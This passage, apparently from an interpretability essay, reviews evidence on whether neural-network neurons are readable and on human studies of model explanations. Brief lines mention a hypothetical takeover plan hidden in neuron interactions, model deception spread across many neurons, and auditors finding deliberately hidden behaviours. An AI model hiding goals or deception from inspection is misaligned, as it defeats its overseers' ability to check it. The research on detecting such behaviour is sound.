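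Another piece of evidence for superposition was a circuit, a group of connected neurons, that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019. A car concept in one layer seemed to spread into several dog neurons in the next. They thought the network was storing the car concept in a combination of dog neurons so that later layers could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit that stores and recovers a concept this way.

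Cammarata's best evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. In the original network, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. He trained new versions with the same data and the same size, but with ordinary architectural improvements that engineers had introduced to help deep layers learn. In the new versions, 99 to 100 per cent of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had made the original layer hard to interpret, these changes shouldn't have fixed the problem, because they added no neurons.

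Cammarata then varied the size of the network over a 300-fold range and found that small networks had coarser concepts. In a small network, a single neuron covered many kinds of car, while in a larger one, separate neurons covered particular kinds. The superposition account predicts instead that a small network should be the most tangled, because it has the most concepts to fit into each neuron.

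Superposition in its simple form fails this test, at least for this family of image networks. The failure doesn't contradict the mathematics of the toy networks. When Elhage and co-authors made concepts strongly correlated and left too little room for them, some networks stored an average of the concepts instead of separate arrows, which is much like having one neuron for all cars. The concepts in the pentagon experiment were independent, so there was nothing to average. Which case a photograph collection resembles more is an empirical question, and for InceptionV1 the answer seems to be the correlated one.

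Cammarata proposes an explanation, called recursive generalization, for the neurons that still look mixed. In this account, a neuron in training begins responding to things related to what it already detects, and then to things related to those. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then extended to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The finished neuron would look like an arbitrary mixture to someone who hadn't seen how each step led to the next.

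Under superposition, a neuron's grouping of concepts is an accident, since many other groupings would have worked nearly as well, and studying it is pointless until someone separates the concepts. If recursive generalization is right, the grouping is informative. But a neuron whose grouping developed in a sensible way can still have several meanings, and a person who sees it fire has to work out which one applies.

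### An audit of a language model

In early inspections, neurons in language models looked far less interpretable than those in image networks. In Anthropic's one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The same year, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI used one language model to write and test explanations for the neurons of another, GPT-2 XL. By the project's most generous measure, about 1.7 per cent of the 307,200 neurons were interpretable.

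Cammarata's new figures are for Qwen3-32B, an open language model, and they count neuron poles. In many recent models a neuron multiplies two weighted sums of the values x that reach it:

output = S(g·x) × (u·x), where S(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

S is a smoothed version of ReLU. The first factor is a gate that is close to zero unless g·x is positive, and the second factor can have either sign. If g·x is 4, for example, the gate is 3.93, and the output is 7.9 when u·x is 2 and −7.9 when u·x is −2. A pole is one sign of a neuron's output. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with minor related ones. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. He reports similar results for much larger models, including Kimi K3.

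The figures of 1.7 and 90 per cent are not directly comparable because, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out on the blog thezvi, the models, the tools and the criteria all changed. Cammarata's return to GPT-2 XL, reported by Hindustan Times, gives a fairer comparison. He now finds one main meaning in about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons, with a sampling error of about four points either way. The same network yielded 1.7 per cent in 2023, so the whole increase must come from better tools and a different standard.

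Better tools would probably explain many of the cases in which a neuron seems to have unrelated jobs. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that seemed to have unrelated jobs because an automated tool examined only the words before each firing. Many of those firings were predictions that the next word would be "boat". In another model, a neuron for words with "pr" also fired on apparently meaningless strings in web addresses. Cammarata decoded the strings and found that they were also "pr" words.

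The evidence that neurons are readable is stronger than the evidence that their labels predict anything, and the evidence that a person could follow a whole prediction through thousands of labelled neurons is weaker still.

### What counts as one job

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch.

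The objection about criteria is strong, and Cammarata concedes much of it. He writes that the share of neurons that respond to one thing depends on how weak a firing has to be before the auditor ignores it, and on whether closely related idioms in two languages count as one thing. The *Titanic* neuron also fires, more weakly, for other voyages and steam engines, so "the *Titanic*", "sea voyages" and "old technology and travel" would all be defensible labels. The broader the labels an auditor accepts, the higher the percentage of neurons that count as responding to one thing. He says he included a number because early readers felt lost without one.

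Counting poles also makes the result look tidier. A neuron that fires positively for one concept and negatively for an unrelated one counts as two clean poles, even though the two concepts share it, as in the opposite pairs of the toy networks. If 90 per cent of poles had a single main concept and the poles were independent of one another, 81 per cent of neurons would have a single main concept at each pole, and many of those neurons could still have two concepts in all. This hardly matters to someone interpreting the network, since the sign of the output shows which concept applies, but it matters a good deal when asking whether concepts share neurons.

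In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), the technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues apply a less subjective criterion to the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. For each firing of a neuron, they trace which earlier neurons caused it and which later neurons used the result. They then group the firings that work in the same way into "modes". Two texts that look unrelated can belong to one mode if the network processes them alike. Most neurons had either a single mode or one whose effects far outweighed those of the others. The paper accepts that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, which is more cautious than the essay's title.

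In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, part of an Anthropic research programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) look at what a neuron contributes instead of what makes it fire. This is simpler because a neuron in a language model adds one fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its output, to a running total that later layers use. Whatever makes the neuron fire, its contribution can change only in size and sign. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, one neuron fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These texts are a strange mixture, but the neuron's contribution is to add "John". An existing automated description of the neuron, based on when it fires, doesn't mention the name.

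Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This doesn't mean that 99 per cent of neurons have one meaning, because a neuron might contribute different things in different cases, depending on its sign. They also found that a neuron's contribution keeps roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers, so an inspector doesn't have to work out its meaning again for each layer.

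*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) notes that the units of learned replacements have scored as more interpretable than individual neurons on standard tests. Transcoders, which replace a layer with a wider and sparser one, have scored higher than autoencoders. But the paper's subtitle calls many of the transcoders' units "neurons in disguise", which would mean that some of the apparent advantage was already in the original network. *Scaling Monosemanticity* rated neurons poorly based on the texts that made them fire, and Shone and Dunlap's "John" neuron would have done badly on that test.

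Together, the 2026 studies are good evidence that people or AI agents can label most neurons in the language models studied, at least where the neurons fire strongly. No precise percentage is available, and there may never be one, because it depends on how broad a label is allowed to be. All of this evidence comes from networks that process images or text. The loan network's inputs have no equivalent of a V shape or the word "John", so its neurons might be harder to name.

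### Predicting from the labels

A clever reader can find something in common between almost any two things, so a label that someone thought of after seeing which inputs made a neuron fire is weak evidence. The label should also predict when the neuron will fire on new inputs. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on neurons and describe each one, then tested the descriptions in several ways.

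A judge model that had only the description of a neuron could tell passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. If the neuron rarely fires, however, most of the passages picked out at that accuracy would be wrong. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage out of a thousand, and the judge is wrong about 5 per cent of passages of either kind. Out of 100,000 passages, it would correctly pick out 95 of the 100 that make the neuron fire and wrongly pick out 4,995 of the others. Random text is also an easy comparison. For a neuron that fires on cricket scores, the label "sport" would separate passages containing them from random text quite well, but not from football reports.

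In the more demanding simulation test, the researchers switched a neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, and then put back values that a simulator had guessed word by word from the description. For strong firings, this repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage, so the descriptions capture most of what a strongly firing neuron does for the model. The agents could also use descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which would be unlikely if the descriptions only fitted past examples.

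The labels work best on strong firings, which also affect the model's output most. Neurons had most of their influence when their output was in the top or bottom 3 per cent of its range of values. When Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2 per cent of outputs to zero on every pass, the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. If the loss were 2.5, such a rise would cut the probability of the correct next word by about 7 per cent on average. This effect is small on typical text, but an average can conceal a few predictions that depended heavily on weak firings, and the labels would explain those predictions worst.

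In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a LessWrong post, testingthewaters (2026) asks what texts the descriptions came from. The main reason to inspect a language model is to anticipate what it will do in unfamiliar situations, so the post proposes tests on gibberish, attempts to trick the model, and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also suggests, sensibly, that an explanation should at least predict the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does.

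Predicting when a neuron will fire falls short of predicting what the network will do. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, provide some evidence on how neurons relate to the network's behaviour. They chose neurons by their labels and contributions, with no further training, and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally beat searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually did less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding a chosen neuron's contribution to the running total steered a model's behaviour about as well as methods that need training. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in a model.

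These practical successes imply that the labels carry real information about behaviour, but a neuron can help detect harmful text without causing the model to produce it. Autoencoders have a poorer record. Astral Codex Ten reports that attempts to use them for tasks such as lie detection generally failed to outperform simpler methods.

Nanda also objects that labels for individual neurons can be incomplete. In a deliberately absurd example that Hindustan Times attributes to him, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Both labels would be accurate, but neither would reveal the plan. Exclusive-or is a simpler case of the same problem, because neither input has any effect on average but the two together determine the output. Labelling neurons one at a time can't rule out interactions among them, and the single-neuron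 simulation test doesn't address this either.

### Following a whole prediction

Even perfect labels might leave a prediction hard to follow if there were too many. Suppose 30 neurons in the loan network's first hidden layer and 25 in its second are active for a refused applicant. Explaining the refusal by concepts would involve 55 labels and up to 750 connections between them. The ten coefficients that describe the network around that applicant give a shorter explanation, and they already have names.

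Language models need far more neurons. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models, with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, needed for each token, allowing the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss that Tigges and colleagues had found. In all four families of dense models, which use every neuron for every token, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. In the Gemma 3 family, for example, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent.

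| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Reading the 286,000 neuron labels for a single token from the largest Gemma model would take 159 hours at two seconds a label. The labels still wouldn't be enough to explain the token, because that many neurons form about 41 billion pairs, and in principle any pair from different layers could interact.

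The same study gives reasons to be careful with the sparsity figure from Tigges and colleagues. Their model is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many blocks of neurons, called experts, while one shared expert handles every token. They kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8 per cent, and left the shared expert intact. When inneratom-ai counted the shared expert too, that rule kept about 18 per cent of the active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the share needed fell to 12 per cent, which is still sparse but less so than 7.8 per cent.

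The router may also make neurons look more specialised than they are. If it sends mostly recipes to one expert, every neuron there will seem to be about cooking. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Nobody has run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied. In that model, the choice of expert depends much less on the token, so the criticism may not apply.

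Cammarata thinks a model's size partly helps researchers understand it. Larger models have neurons that respond to narrower concepts, which makes them easier to recognise. One neuron, for example, responds to the satisfaction of finding that a cheap purchase works better than an expensive one. Each neuron that researchers understand also limits what its neighbours could be doing, as in a crossword. But because the concepts are so narrow, a prediction needs many of them. Cammarata expects something like deception to be built from many smaller parts, so a person couldn't tell whether a model was being deceptive by looking up a single neuron.

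Most explanations would need fewer than 286,000 neurons. That many are required to keep all of the model's predictions nearly intact, including the grammar, the spelling and the probability of every word it might have used. Explaining why the model wrote "Paris" and not "Rome" requires only the neurons that favoured one over the other. In 2025, the research organisation Transluce showed that circuits made of neurons can be both small and faithful to the model's behaviour, as inneratom-ai acknowledges.

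When Shone and Dunlap studied how models recall facts, they usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so the recall was interpretable even though it was spread out. In this respect, the models resemble a random forest more than a scorecard, because each part is easy to understand but the answer comes from adding up a great many of them.

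Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, quoted in *Media Monitor*, estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of a leading model's inner workings. That figure and Cammarata's 90 per cent can both be roughly right. Cammarata's estimate concerns whether a neuron has one main function when examined, while a model's workings also include how its neurons combine, and those combinations far outnumber the neurons.

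## Studies of people using models and explanations

Linear models seem easier to explain than black boxes because people can see one coefficient for each input. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments that tested whether seeing the coefficients helps. The 3,800 participants were Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

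### Showing people the formula

Participants estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for, with help from a linear regression. One version of the regression used two inputs:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The other version used eight inputs, including the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Every participant saw all eight facts about each apartment and the model's prediction, but only some saw the coefficients. The researchers chose ordinary apartments for which both versions gave the same rounded price, so for these apartments the groups differed only in how much of the model they could see.

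The first experiment had 1,250 participants in five groups of about 250. After ten practice apartments, participants in four of the groups guessed what the model would predict for each new apartment, saw its prediction, and then estimated the actual price. The fifth group had no model. The table gives average results for ten ordinary apartments.

| Group | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Gap between own estimate and the prediction | Error in estimating the price |
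|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, coefficients shown | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Two inputs, coefficients hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight inputs, coefficients shown | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Eight inputs, coefficients hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

Seeing two coefficients reduced the error in guessing the model's prediction by about a third. People who saw eight coefficients guessed slightly worse than people who saw none. A second experiment, with 750 people and apartment prices cut to a tenth, showed the same pattern. The eight-input formula is simulatable in Lipton's sense because a person could work through it by hand, but the participants, who were paid a flat fee of $2.50, probably didn't do eight multiplications for each apartment.

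Having a model made people's price estimates much more accurate, but seeing its coefficients made almost no difference. Participants would have done even better by copying the model's predictions. Those who saw the coefficients of a two-input model followed its predictions no more closely than those who had an eight-input model with its coefficients hidden.

### Catching the model's mistakes

The last two apartments in each of these experiments were unusual. One, which the researchers invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The two-input formula gives a price of $1,516,000, which is far too high because every bathroom adds $350,000 even when there is only one bedroom. In both experiments, people who saw the coefficients stayed closer to the model's price than people who didn't, although seeing the bathroom coefficient might have helped them notice the problem. They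 also made worse estimates for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which sold for $649,000 when the models predicted $1.1 to $1.2 million.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they saw the model. This time, seeing the coefficients neither helped nor hurt them on the unusual apartments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the coefficients had distracted people from the apartments themselves. In the fourth experiment, they therefore warned some of the 800 participants that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. The table gives the average estimates for the three-bathroom apartment, which the model again priced at about $1.5 million.

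| | Coefficients shown | Coefficients hidden |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | $1.43 million | $1.32 million |
| Warning | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |

The warning removed the difference, which fits the distraction theory, although the experiment didn't record what people paid attention to. A warning like this is possible only if a person or another program has already identified the case as unusual.

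Both the "clear" and the "black-box" model in these experiments were linear regressions, so the results measure the effect of displaying coefficients, not how linear models compare with forests or networks. The participants were also laypeople with little time. The researchers themselves found the coefficients useful when they invented the three-bathroom apartment, because they could see how much the model would overvalue it. They note that this would have been harder with a black box. A lender's analyst who has weeks to study a scorecard is in a position like the researchers', while a refused applicant is more like the participants.

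### When explanation methods disagree

A forest or a network has no list of coefficients, so people often use attribution scores instead. Different methods can give different scores for the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They worried about disagreements over which inputs ranked highest, their order and their signs, but not about differences in the exact numbers. One described a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

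Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods. LIME fits a small linear model to the black box's outputs for cases similar to the one being explained, and KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values. The other four use how steeply the model's output changes with each input. For a neural network trained on seven inputs from the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. The methods generally disagreed more on German credit data with 20 inputs, and they disagreed even more on news articles, where each word was an input. For the articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position.

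For photographs, agreement between methods depended on whether they scored large regions or single pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP scored large regions, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, two of the slope-based methods, scored single pixels, and their correlation was 0.001.

The methods also disagreed about logistic regression, though no more than about the network. The linear loan model shows how this can happen even when every coefficient is known. The table assumes that borrowers average 6,000 in monthly income, 40 per cent credit use, and 0.1 payments 90 or more days late.

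| Input | Slope | Slope × applicant's value | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income (thousands) | +6 | +30 | −6 |
| Share of credit limits in use (%) | −0.8 | −40 | −8 |
| Payments 90 or more days late | −45 | 0 | +4.5 |

All three columns are correct. The slope gives the effect of one more unit of an input. The other two columns differ only in whether they compare the applicant's value with zero or with the average, so income counts for the applicant in one column and against them in another.

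This probably explains a pattern in the tabular results. Plain slopes agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages the slopes at nearby points, and slope times value agreed with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. In a linear model, the two methods in each pair give identical scores if Integrated Gradients starts from zero. Some of the disagreement therefore arises because the methods measure different things, not because the model is opaque. Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement may grow with a model's complexity, but their evidence on trees is limited because forests and boosted trees have no useful slopes, so only LIME and KernelSHAP could be compared on them.

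To learn how people choose between conflicting explanations, the researchers showed another 25 people, about half of them from universities, pairs of explanations of the COMPAS network's predictions. When the explanations disagreed, participants chose KernelSHAP 67 per cent of the time it was available, and slope times value 7 per cent. Their main reasons were that one method had better theory or a newer paper supporting it (33 per cent), that one explanation matched their intuition (32 per cent), and that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23 per cent). None of these reasons involves checking the explanation against the model. Relying on intuition seems especially risky, because it favours explanations that make a badly behaved model look sensible.

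Fourteen of these participants had met such conflicts in their own work. Seven resolved them with personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and two measured how faithful each explanation was to the model. The paper's headline figure, that 86 per cent used arbitrary rules or didn't know what to do, refers to 12 of these 14 people.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods disagree less about them, with a setting that controls how much the disagreement is reduced. A lender would then not have to choose between two conflicting explanations of a refusal. But agreement doesn't make an explanation right, and the loan table has three sets of scores that disagree even though all are correct.

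### Effects on decisions

Fraud analysts often see Shapley values next to a model's risk score. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps. Several of them work for Feedzai, whose analysts and fraud-review system they used. Their 37 participants, including professional analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases from five data sets on subjects such as fraud and credit. The risk scores came from boosted trees or logistic regression. For each case, participants saw the score with either no explanation or one of eight versions of the Shapley value, and decided whether the case was risky.

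None of the eight versions clearly improved accuracy. Compared with no explanation, they multiplied the odds of a correct decision by between 0.76 and 1.19, averaging about 0.95. They multiplied the odds of greater confidence by between 1.02 and 1.58. The paper says that explanations "consistently" increased confidence, but the increase was statistically clear for only four versions.

The accuracy results are too imprecise to rule out a useful benefit. For the version with the best result, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.8 to 1.7. If analysts were right 80 per cent of the time without an explanation, this range would correspond to between 76 and 87 per cent with one. The main results also combine boosted trees with logistic regression, so they don't show whether explanations help more when a model has no coefficients to read.

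More worryingly, the explanations that raised analysts' confidence the most were often wrong about which input mattered most. To get Shapley values fast enough for live fraud review, the researchers trained another model to estimate them. In the two versions that raised confidence the most, the top-scoring input matched that of a slower, more accurate calculation only 63 and 53 per cent of the time.

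Two other recent studies also found little benefit from explanations. In one, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants saw an AI's prediction first and an explanation afterwards, which separates the effects of the two. When the AI was wrong, participants were right 33.67 per cent of the time both before and after the explanation. When the AI was right, their accuracy fell slightly after the explanation, from 64.81 to 62.04 per cent.

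*Beyond AI advice* (2026) re-analysed 50,390 decisions by 1,423 people who had received AI advice with explanations. Expert dermatologists were no more accurate with explained advice than with advice alone. Combining independent human and AI judgments raised their accuracy by three percentage points. This approach was more accurate than explained advice in 11 of the 16 kinds studied.

The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated review of experiments on people working with AI. Compared with working alone, people gained more from working with AI in experiments where it gave an explanation (p = 0.002). But those experiments may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as how good the AI was, and the review found that people also gained more when the AI was better than they were. Experiments that vary only the explanation test its effect better,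 but they cover few tasks, so the review is still a reason not to dismiss explanations altogether.

### Useful explanations and true ones

Results from these experiments apply to particular people doing particular tasks, and researchers often choose people who can follow the explanations. *CoAX* (2026), for example, studied how well 335 people could predict an AI's decisions, after excluding another 165 who failed a simple comprehension test. A third of the applicants a lender refuses might also fail such a test, but the lender can't exclude them.

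An explanation may improve people's decisions even if it contains no true information about the model. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analysed an experiment in which people used an AI to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that LIME scored as important improved their accuracy, but so did highlighting random words, which carried no information about the AI's reasons. People were right only 51.1 per cent of the time without the AI, so the highlighting may have helped simply because it led them to follow the AI more often.

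A true explanation also may not help people predict a model's output. The eight coefficients described the apartment model completely and exactly, yet people who saw them predicted its output no better than people who did not.

To study how an explanation's correctness affects its usefulness, researchers need a model whose reasons they already know. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) therefore used a simulated AI that classified graphs by a known stretch of each curve. Participants learned from highlighting that overlapped the right stretch by 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent, and then had to predict the AI's answers without highlighting. Nobody knows the reasons of a trained forest or network in advance, so checking an explanation of one requires experiments on the model, such as Balfaqih and Arief's test of replacing the top-ranked inputs with their averages.
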